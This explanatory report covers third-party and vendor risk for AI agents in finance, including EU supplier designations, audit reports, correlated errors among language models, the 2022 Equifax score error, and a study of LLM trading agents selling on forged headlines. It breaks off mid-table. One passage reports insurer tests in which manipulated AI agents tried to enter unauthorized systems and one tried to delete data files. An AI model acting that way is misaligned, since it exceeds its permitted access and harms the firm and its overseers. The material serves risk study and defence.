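On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA. They drew on the registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities considered each supplier's importance to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

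The list has 19 companies. Most provide cloud services, data centres, networks or business software, but some supply data. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* includes market intelligence among the services covered. Three groups of suppliers matter most to agents:

| Type of supplier | On the first EU list? |
|---|---|
| Market data | Yes, including Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk, part of the London Stock Exchange Group |
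| Verification | No company that mainly verifies identities, although LSEG's group also sells World-Check, a database for sanctions screening |
| AI models | No specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which host AI models, are included |

The authorities can request information from a designated company, inspect its premises and issue recommendations, according to Infrastructure Brief's *ESAs designate IBM critical under DORA*. Designation means that many firms depend on the company. It is not a licence or a certificate of quality, and those firms still have to manage their own use of the company.

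The UK regime took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must test its resilience, assess itself every year and report serious incidents to regulators and the firms it serves. A year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated anyone, so no market-data, verification or AI-model company had duties under the regime. The Treasury Committee's January 2026 report criticised the delay.

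The Bank Service Company Act lets American bank supervisors examine some companies that provide services to banks. FINRA's authority covers its member brokers and their staff, so FINRA generally has to deal with a weak data vendor through the brokers that use that vendor.

### What an assurance report establishes

A vendor that does not want hundreds of customers inspecting its offices may offer a SOC 2 report instead. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months, and describes the accountants' tests and any failures they found.

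Suppose the sanctions vendor provides a clean Type 2 report for January to September. The report is useful evidence that the vendor restricted access to its systems and followed its procedures for changing software, but much weaker evidence that the screening works.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity is the closest to what the broker needs, because it concerns whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Even a report that includes it does not normally measure how many Turkish spellings of Arabic names the matching software misses, and a vendor can follow every procedure correctly while using a poor matching method.

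The report may also leave out the cloud host or data supplier, and its conclusions depend on customers operating certain controls themselves. Starling's check failed because of how the bank had configured its screening, and a screening vendor could easily receive a clean report despite that kind of fault. Software released in November would fall outside the January-to-September period.

Devin argues in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that third-party assurance does not always show why a firm was justified in relying on a particular AI output when it did. A SOC 2 report could help show that the vendor managed its systems well in June, but the broker would still need the recorded answer, version and list date to defend releasing a particular withdrawal.

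Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has similar limits. The FSB describes it as independent validation of how a supplier governs AI, but the certification does not cover the accuracy of each answer.

The value of any such report also depends on the auditor, whom the vendor usually chooses and pays. In May 2024 the SEC announced its finding that staff at the accounting firm BF Borgers had copied documents from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The firm's deficient work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings. The firm and its owner settled for a combined $14 million and accepted permanent suspension from practice before the SEC. The case shows that an auditor can sign off on tests that nobody carried out, although it concerned company accounts and does not show how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable.

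EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* alleges a broader gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI sells independent assurance, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A broker can rely less on both the vendor and the auditor by comparing the report with its own test results and asking about any differences.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The FSB published its draft practices for AI on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. In the twelfth practice, which concerns suppliers, the FSB asks firms to manage performance, transparency, data quality, supply-chain and concentration risks, and business continuity. The draft builds on existing third-party guidance and adds AI-specific tools such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's data, intended uses and known limitations.

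The FSB acknowledges that these documents are generally not tailored to finance. A model card may explain how a developer built an agent but not how a bank can safely connect it to a payment system. If a firm cannot get enough information, the FSB recommends compensating controls, such as testing the product more before use, limiting it to low-risk tasks at first and having people supervise it more closely. If the risk is still too high, the firm may decide not to use the product.

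JPMorgan Chase supported the general approach but objected that many of the practices assume firms have enough information to evaluate and oversee their agents. It wrote that effective oversight of agents from outside suppliers "may, in some cases, depend on" what the supplier can do and what it discloses. It asked policymakers to expect minimum controls and adequate transparency from suppliers.

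The FSB's own draft describes the problem more strongly, reporting in a case study of internationally active banks that firms "often have limited visibility" into suppliers' training data, model details and use of customer data. The GFMA (2026), a trade body for global financial markets, also wanted AI developers to join the discussion to improve transparency.

JPMorgan Chase has an interest in shifting some of this work to suppliers, and it gave no example of a supplier refusing information. Its request is still reasonable, because some facts are available only from the supplier. A bank can test how an agent responds to 1,000 cases, but those tests won't show whether the supplier will replace the model next week. If one of the world's largest banks wants help getting such information, a broker with 20,000 accounts probably has less chance of getting it alone.

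The final version appeared on 15 October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. It also described a life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these faults before live use, which supports the FSB's advice to test before deployment.

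The 12 practices remain voluntary and are written for financial firms. They can encourage a bank to ask an AI developer for a change notice, but they don't require the developer to provide one.

### Can a small broker oversee a dominant vendor?

A dominant data vendor can refuse to give a small broker a contractual right to audit it. The vendor may have thousands of customers and no reason to negotiate with one that pays $120,000 a year. Even with the right to audit, the broker might not have anyone qualified to examine the vendor's software. A rule written on the assumption that small brokers can inspect every supplier could therefore produce many questionnaires but little oversight.

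Pooled audits reduce the cost to each broker. If an audit costs $200,000 and 50 brokers share it, each pays $4,000. The group also has more bargaining power, and the vendor has to host only one inspection. The FSB and DORA both allow pooled audits. But the brokers have to agree on what to examine, and a shared audit cannot cover each broker's own settings. The example broker would still have to test that its account screens every customer against the whole sanctions list.

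Direct supervision is the strongest way to get information that a vendor would refuse to give even to a group of customers. A supervisor can demand documents and compare incidents across firms. But direct supervision will probably reach only the largest suppliers, and the first EU list omits companies that mainly verify identities. Supervisors also focus on failures that threaten the financial system, so a screening service that stays online but misses 5% of listed people may never attract their attention.

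Standard disclosures would probably help small firms soonest. Every sanctions vendor could publish the date of its latest list, its current software version, its main subcontractors and its catch rate on a common set of names. A broker could then compare vendors without negotiating access to any of them. The format must specify the test cases, because otherwise each vendor will choose cases it handles well. Someone independent must also check a sample of the published figures.

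FINRA already helps brokers collectively in a more modest way. In January 2025 it asked them to update their information on the vendors they use, particularly for mission-critical systems, and it has used the answers to warn affected firms about security and other vendor problems. If FINRA learns of a problem in time, it can warn a small broker whose contract does not require the vendor to do so.

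The objection is right about inspecting a vendor's internal systems, but it is a weaker excuse for not checking the vendor's answers, since even a small broker can run the tests of names, list dates and prices described earlier. A sensible rule would hold the broker responsible for those tests and for limiting what its agent does with doubtful results, and the vendor responsible for disclosing changes that outsiders cannot see. American rules cover the broker's responsibilities reasonably well but give supervisors little direct power to require those disclosures from a broker's data vendor.

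If the vendor refuses to disclose enough and the broker has no practical alternative, the broker can still reduce its reliance on the service. It could require a second price source before releasing orders, or keep new accounts frozen until another check is complete, as it would during an outage. These restrictions sacrifice some of the speed that made the agent attractive, but they reduce how much the broker can lose by relying on vendor claims it cannot verify.

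## How one faulty check affects many decisions

An employee who believes one wrong "clear" result makes one mistake, but if a vendor's software returns "clear" for everyone, the example broker's agent keeps accepting customers the check should have flagged until someone notices. Trades can influence one another by moving prices, but a faulty check can affect many decisions that have no such link. It lets two customers through even though opening an account for one has no effect on the other's application.

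### Exposure

The number of decisions at risk depends on the agent's speed and on how long the fault lasts:

exposure = decisions per hour × hours needed to detect and stop the fault

At the example broker, a 15-minute fault exposes 1,000 decisions, and one that lasts all day exposes 32,000. A clerk who handles ten applications an hour would expose two or three in 15 minutes and 80 in a day. If the broker doubles the agent's speed, it has to halve the time it takes to find and stop faults to keep its exposure the same.

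Exposure is the number of decisions that used the faulty check, and usually only some of those decisions are wrong. For example, a credit score that is 5 points too low does not change the decision for an applicant who is 60 points above the cut-off.

How long a fault takes to detect depends on whom it harms. Customers complain within hours if a check wrongly refuses them, but a false pass benefits the customer, so nobody complains. This is partly why Starling's sanctions check could stay faulty for five and a half years.

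### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose a check is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the broker uses it for 10,000 decisions. The expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the errors have a common cause. But the actual number can vary a little or enormously:

variance of the number of errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Here N is the number of decisions, p is the chance that any one is wrong, and r is the correlation between errors. If r is 0, an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in another. If r is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together.

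The formula follows from counting each decision as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each decision then has a variance of p(1 − p), so N of them contribute N p(1 − p). Each decision also varies together with the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1) r p(1 − p). The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of errors typically strays from 10:

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
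|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10 | 316 |

If errors are independent, only about one batch in 600 will have more than 20 of them. If errors are fully shared, 999 batches in 1,000 have none, and all 10,000 decisions are wrong in the remaining one. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the number of errors per batch about ten times what it would be if they were independent, because each decision is correlated with 9,999 others.

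A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a shared check is safe. If the broker ran one fully shared batch every trading day, it would have a 78% chance of seeing no errors in a year.

### Why a second check may add little

The obvious response is to add a second check. If two checks each miss 1% of bad applications and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is:

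0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause in common, such as an error in an address database that both vendors buy. The shared cause makes both checks fail in 0.1% of cases. The other failures, 0.9% for each check, still coincide only by chance:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

Of 10,000 bad applications, one check alone would pass 100, two independent checks would pass one, and these two would pass about 11. The second check is still worth having, but it is far less effective than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce the number passed only from about 11 to about 10. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce it to about 6, so the broker gains more by finding out what its two vendors have in common than by hiring a third.

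Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards at once because they depend on the same thing. Since the 1970s, they have used calculations like this one to analyze the safety of nuclear plants.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Duplicate hardware works well against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a design fault, which every copy shares. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes this point about software, where nothing wears out and every fault is a design fault.

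One answer is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide. Computer scientists first proposed this method, N-version programming, in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Some safety systems used two programs and failed closed when the two disagreed. The Airbus A310's wing-flap system disconnected, and railway signals in Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red. This protection did not work if both programs made the same mistake at the same time.

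*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had tested heavily.

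Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine, on the other side of the country, failed on all of the same inputs.

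About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings, in which case two well-tested products could have more of their remaining errors in common than two poor ones.

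Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and conclusions. The original paper acknowledges that it covers one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. It does not conclude that N-version programming never works.

The published counts show that voting helped a good deal. The average version failed on 702 of the million tests, while two or more versions in a randomly chosen group of three would fail on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about one.

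A firm cannot easily prove that its own checks are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in extremely reliable systems. Two independent checks that each fail once in a million cases would both fail on the same case once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that rate. A firm has to look for shared causes of failure by asking where each check gets its data and software.

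### Correlated errors among language models

Interest in the method has revived because language models now write programs cheaply. Shape of Code describes people using these models to produce many versions of a program from one specification. Whether this improves reliability depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers, using several hundred models in its largest dataset. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more errors in common. On one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. A broker that buys models from two AI companies therefore can't assume that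 their answers are independent.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

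In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

This figure comes from the same reasoning as the variance formula. If each forecaster's error has variance v, the average error of n forecasters has variance v × [1 + (n − 1) × r] ÷ n. For m independent forecasters, it would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives:

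m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Adding more agents barely helps, because m cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.43 here. Begin and colleagues tried up to 40 agents and found no gain in accuracy.

The ten agents were copies of one small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not measure ten different products. When the researchers compared four different small models, the correlation fell to 0.40, at which ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The questions also came from a test about common misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on ordinary work.

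Part of the similarity arises because developers usually train a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between repeated runs from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1. GPT-4o is now an old model, but given the finding that accurate models share more errors, there is little reason to expect newer ones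 to be more independent.

### Using one model to check another

These correlations matter directly to a broker that has a second model review its agent's decisions. Suppose that the agent and the checker are each wrong in 5% of cases. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between the two | Both wrong | Agent's errors the checker catches | Errors missed in 32,000 decisions |
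|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95.0% | 80 |
| 0.40 | 2.15% | 57.0% | 688 |
| 0.70 | 3.58% | 28.5% | 1,144 |

Begin and colleagues found the correlations of 0.40 between different models and 0.70 between copies of the same model. Their questions had nothing to do with reviewing orders, so the broker has to measure the correlation on its own cases. It can plant wrong decisions, as it can for human reviewers. These should be the kind its agent makes, because a checker that catches 95% of randomly invented errors may catch a much smaller share of the agent's own.

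Buying the checker from a different company than the agent helps, but giving it different evidence probably helps more. If both read the same forged headline, both can be wrong, even if they use very different models. Ordinary software should still enforce exact rules, such as spending limits, because there is no reason to expect it to fail on the cases that confuse a language model.

### The Equifax credit-score error of 2022

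On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that Equifax had put "test code" on the live server and that some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current one. This could distort, for example, the record of whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card bill.

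Scoring formulas such as FICO's worked as designed, but their inputs were wrong. Equifax also sold some of these inputs directly, so companies that calculated their own scores could also get wrong scores.

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and completed the fix on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The fault lasted 22 days, 17 of them after the investigation had started. If requests for scores arrived at a steady rate, more than three-quarters of those made during the fault came after Equifax had begun investigating. Faster detection could have shortened the fault by at most five days, whereas a rule to return to the old code as soon as scores looked wrong could have shortened it by far more.

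Estimates of how many people the error affected differ because they count different things. Freddie Mac (2022), a government-backed company that buys American mortgages from lenders, said that about 12% of Equifax credit reports from the period may have contained errors. The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more in either direction. The widest count, about four million people, includes anyone for whom Equifax sent a third party a changed score or input, however small the change.

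Lenders had little reason to doubt the scores, which came from the usual source in the usual form. A test for old or missing data would have found nothing wrong. The error also reached lenders that did not deal with Equifax directly, because other companies resell its data. Fannie Mae (2022), the other mortgage buyer, warned of this on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the full fix.

Some lenders and insurers charged more than they would have with correct scores, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Equifax said only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that "thousands" may have received worse terms. Both statements could be true, because a lower score changes a decision only near a cut-off.

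Mortgage lenders had some protection because they commonly get scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one. Suppose the correct scores are 684, 690 and 702, and the 690 comes from Equifax. If an error lowers the Equifax score by 25 points to 665, the middle score becomes 684, a drop of six points. A lender that used Equifax alone would see the full 25-point drop.

The mortgage buyers also arranged for affected loans to be repriced. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter (LL-2022-02)* (2022) did not require lenders to reconsider whether to make the loan, but it did require the price to reflect the corrected score. Fannie Mae sent lenders lists of the affected loans it had already bought through its automated system, and repriced them unless the lender objected within 45 days.

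This could help only people whose loans had gone through, because applicants who had been refused had no loan to reprice. Equifax advised people who suspected they had been affected to contact the lender themselves. It also reimbursed lenders that compensated their customers.

Equifax paid $725,000 to New York and $485,000 to Pennsylvania, where it estimated that about 51,000 people seeking credit had received lower scores. It also paid a federal penalty of $15 million for the score error and for poor handling of consumer disputes, according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The largest sum is a $100 million class action settlement, which a federal court preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That is $25 for each of four million people before legal fees, although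 only those who file a claim will receive a share. Equifax denies liability in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), and it accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

The same order shows that Equifax itself depended on a shared check. Until February 2023, it generally sent disputes about bankruptcy records to an outside vendor and accepted the answers without meaningfully testing the vendor's data. Its procedures did not have staff check the federal courts' low-cost online records, even when a consumer had sent documents that contradicted the vendor's answer. A lender that used Equifax's reports could thus rely on an error from a vendor it did not know about.

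### When sharing one check is still better

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. According to a summary by Begin and colleagues, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can make collective decisions worse through correlated failures.

A credit check shared by every lender can leave good applicants unable to borrow anywhere, even if it is the most accurate check available. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants. Those people, 1 in 50, are refused by every lender. If each lender instead had its own independent check that wrongly refused 5%, only 1 in 8,000 good applicants who tried three lenders would be refused by all of them. Each lender would make more mistakes, but almost every good applicant would get a loan somewhere.

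Using different checks can also help criminals. If ten brokers have independent identity checks that each miss 5% of fraudsters, a fraudster who applies to all ten has about a 40% chance of opening at least one account. If the brokers share one check that misses 5%, the chance is only 5%, but a fraudster who passes can open accounts at all ten. The expected number of fraudulent accounts is the same in both cases. Sharing a check is therefore better if one account is enough to do all the damage, and worse if each additional account adds more damage than the last.

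For a single firm, relying on one more accurate check means fewer errors on average but a small chance of a very large number at once. Suppose the example broker can send 10,000 decisions through one check that is wrong 0.1% of the time, or spread them over several checks that are each wrong 0.5% of the time. It should expect 10 errors with the single check and 50 with the others. If each error costs $100 to fix, the single check saves $4,000 on average.

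Against this, the broker has to set the extra cost of a mass failure, such as lawsuits and lost customers, beyond the $100 for each error. If the single check's errors are fully shared, a mass failure happens once in 1,000 batches. The single check is then the better choice as long as the extra cost is below:

$4,000 ÷ 0.001 = $4 million

A large bank could absorb a $4 million loss, but a broker with 20,000 accounts might not survive it. The kind of decision also matters. Accuracy should count for more than the risk of mass failure when the firm can reverse a wrong refusal the next day, since such errors rarely lead to disaster, but for less when the firm can't recover a withdrawal.

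Some data should come from only one source. A government's own sanctions list determines who is under its sanctions, so a second list compiled by someone else only helps a broker notice that its copy is out of date. Variety is more useful in the software that matches names against the list. A shared check can also be easier to repair. Equifax could recalculate the scores for every lender at once, which would have been much harder if each lender had made its own error.

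### Comparing the remedies

A firm that keeps a shared check can make a fault less likely to get through, find it sooner, limit how many decisions it reaches, or correct those decisions afterwards:

| Remedy | Effect at the example broker | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second source | Stops an action when the two sources disagree | Errors in data that both sources use |
| Staged rollout, with 5% of decisions in the first hour | Exposes 200 decisions in that hour instead of 4,000 | Faults that appear later or without a new release |
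| Test cases with known answers every 15 minutes | Detects a broad fault after at most 1,000 decisions | Faults that affect only rare cases |
| Limit of 500 decisions between passed tests | Caps exposure at 500 | The same rare faults |
| Recall | Corrects decisions after the fault | Payments the firm can't recover |

An independent second source is the only one of these measures that can stop the first wrong decision. It is also the most expensive, because the broker pays for two sources and has to resolve every disagreement between them. It makes most sense for large withdrawals and other actions the broker cannot undo.

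Staged rollout suits faults that arrive with a software update, as the Equifax error did. The vendor runs the old and new versions side by side and compares their results before moving everyone over. If the new code changes 12% of results, a comparison of 50 random files has a 99.8% chance of showing at least one difference. Staff then have to decide whether the difference is an improvement or a fault. A one-day trial could still miss an error involving a fixed date if that date was recent, because the results would drift apart only over time. The vendor should repeat the comparison for several weeks, with some test files dated in the future.

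The Pennsylvania settlement, which has a similar aim, requires Equifax to review the development and testing of any change likely to harm credit scores before it goes live, and to teach developers to keep test systems separate from live ones. But a broker can't make a vendor roll out changes in stages unless their contract gives the broker that right.

Test cases with known answers need much less cooperation. The broker could send ten invented or old cases to the vendor every 15 minutes, which would add 40 requests to the 4,000 decisions an hour. This works well for finding faults that affect many cases, which also cause the largest losses, but it often misses rare ones. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has an 82% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests, which helps explain how the students' errors got past Knight and Leveson's acceptance test. The broker should therefore choose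 difficult cases, such as borderline scores and unusual spellings, and change them from time to time.

Combined with these tests, a limit on decisions caps the number that a faulty check can affect. The software counts the decisions that depend on a check and stops at 500 until the next test passes. At full speed the agent would reach the limit every seven and a half minutes, so the tests would have to run at least that often to avoid interrupting it. The cap covers only faults that the tests can detect, but it does not depend on anyone reading an alert.

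The broker could also divide its decisions between two vendors. If they are equally accurate and fail independently, this halves the number of decisions that one fault can affect but doubles the chance that some fault occurs. In the earlier example, the expected number of errors stays at 10, while the standard deviation falls from 316 to 223. Dividing the work therefore mainly protects a firm against ruin.

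Once someone has stopped the fault, the broker begins the recall. It finds the affected decisions in its records, runs the corrected check on the original inputs and compares the results. Equifax identified affected people this way, by simulating the scores they would have received without the error. If the broker reran a day's 32,000 decisions and 12% of the results changed, staff would have 3,840 to examine. Software could reduce that number by first removing cases where the change did not affect the outcome. The recall should include refusals, because those customers have left and may never learn that the check was wrong.

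It also has to allow time for the repair. In March 2022 Equifax made a separate coding error that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had been creating since 2020.

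## When agents at many firms react to the same information

A fault can spread further in a market than inside one firm. The first agents to act on a false headline change the price that every other agent sees, so the fault can reach even firms that never received the headline.

### How a sale becomes a signal

Suppose someone forges a report that a company is under investigation. Agents at several brokers read it and sell, and the share price falls from $100 to $98. Another broker's software has blocked the report because no second source confirms it, but that broker's agent still receives the new price. The price passes every market-data test described earlier because the shares did trade at $98. If the agent tends to sell when prices fall, it sells too, and the price that agents elsewhere receive falls to $97.

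An agent that has read the report may take the falling price as confirmation that the report is right. But the price fell only because other agents had read the same report, so the fall is not additional evidence.

Let f be the further fall that agents cause for each 1% the price has already lost. Their sales add up over several rounds:

total fall = first fall × (1 + f + f² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − f), if f is below 1

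A first fall of 2% grows to a total of 4% if f is 0.5, and 10% if f is 0.8. If f is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall stops only when the agents have nothing left to sell or other investors buy enough.

This feedback occurred in markets before language models existed. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Agents could make the feedback stronger because many of them read the same news and run on the same few models, whose errors are correlated.

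### Two false headlines that moved markets

After the false Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House in April 2013, American share prices fell about 1% within minutes, erasing $136 billion of market value. They recovered once the agency disowned the report. Many people reposted the tweet, but no other news organisation confirmed it. A rule requiring a second source would have stopped an agent from trading on it.

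That rule would have worked less well on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of new American tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause. In a television interview that morning, Hassett had said only that the president would decide. The broadcaster CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% on the day to a gain of more than 3%, then lost most of that gain after the White House called the report false.

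An agent looking for two reputable outlets would have found CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters had copied CNBC, and neither had obtained the statement from Hassett. The software has to count original sources instead of outlets, as it does for prices. Testing whether the claim sounded plausible would not have helped either, because the president announced a real 90-day pause two days later.

### How three models reacted to false news

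*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 study, is the most detailed test of this problem and introduced a rating scheme for trading agents called FARSIGHT. The researchers first rated 15 published designs. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

They then asked three models what to do with 300 shares of a company. In some cases the model also saw an invented, unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. In a second test, the researchers replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. One was a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The table gives the share of answers in which each model sold:

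| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |

When the models sold because of the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna usually held its shares after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and its stated reason was nearly always that the news needed confirmation. It did not apply the same caution to the Emulex release.

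The researchers had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the 2013 tweet, and this changed Gemini's result. With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It had apparently recalled the event instead of assessing the claim, and recall would not help against a new forgery.

The models differed more when the price fell without any news. Luna never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought more of a falling share it had just acquired, but sometimes sold one that was losing money. Luna has an f of zero in the formula above, so it can start a crash but not worsen one that others started, while DeepSeek can do both.

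### From 300 shares to a crash

The researchers next put up to 800 agents into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Each bought or sold as often as the real model had in the same situation. Other simulated investors, called value traders, bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The researchers counted a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value as a flash crash.

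Without agents, the false SEC report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it caused a crash in 2% of runs, and with 200 it caused one in 92%. With 300 agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents copied.

The speed of the sales explains most of this. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so steady selling pushes the price down to the point where they buy as fast as others sell:

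fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

In another test, an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. The 400 agents also own 120,000 shares in total, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes of the headline, at about 470 shares a second. At that rate, the formula gives a fall of about $5.80. The average fall in the simulation was larger, 9.6%, because agents sell their whole positions at once and each sale moves the price more when the market is already volatile.

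The investors who owned these 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing. A forger who bet on a fall before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

Several changes made a crash less likely with 200 agents, but most of them stopped working with 400:

| Change to the simulation, with DeepSeek's decisions as the baseline | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
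|---|---|---|
| No change | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent decides on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| The headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents have five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Agents use a mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |

Spreading decisions over time helped most, because it gave the value traders longer to buy. A crash then took more agents, but 600 agents on separate cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Mixing the models did not help, because all three usually sold on this headline. It helped a little when a crash began elsewhere, because Luna's agents did not sell in response to the falling price.

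In a simulated crash like the one in 2010, trading agents deepened the fall in price, especially when they made decisions more often. The price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents that decided every four minutes. When those agents decided every minute, it fell 35.9%.

### Which controls stopped the crashes

The researchers tested four controls. Corroboration kept agents from acting on a headline without a second source. A rule-based halt, which did not call the language model, froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. An exchange pause copied the limit up-limit down system for large American shares.

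The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents. The ordinary sale is the 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes:

| Control | False headline | Ordinary sale | Crash from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
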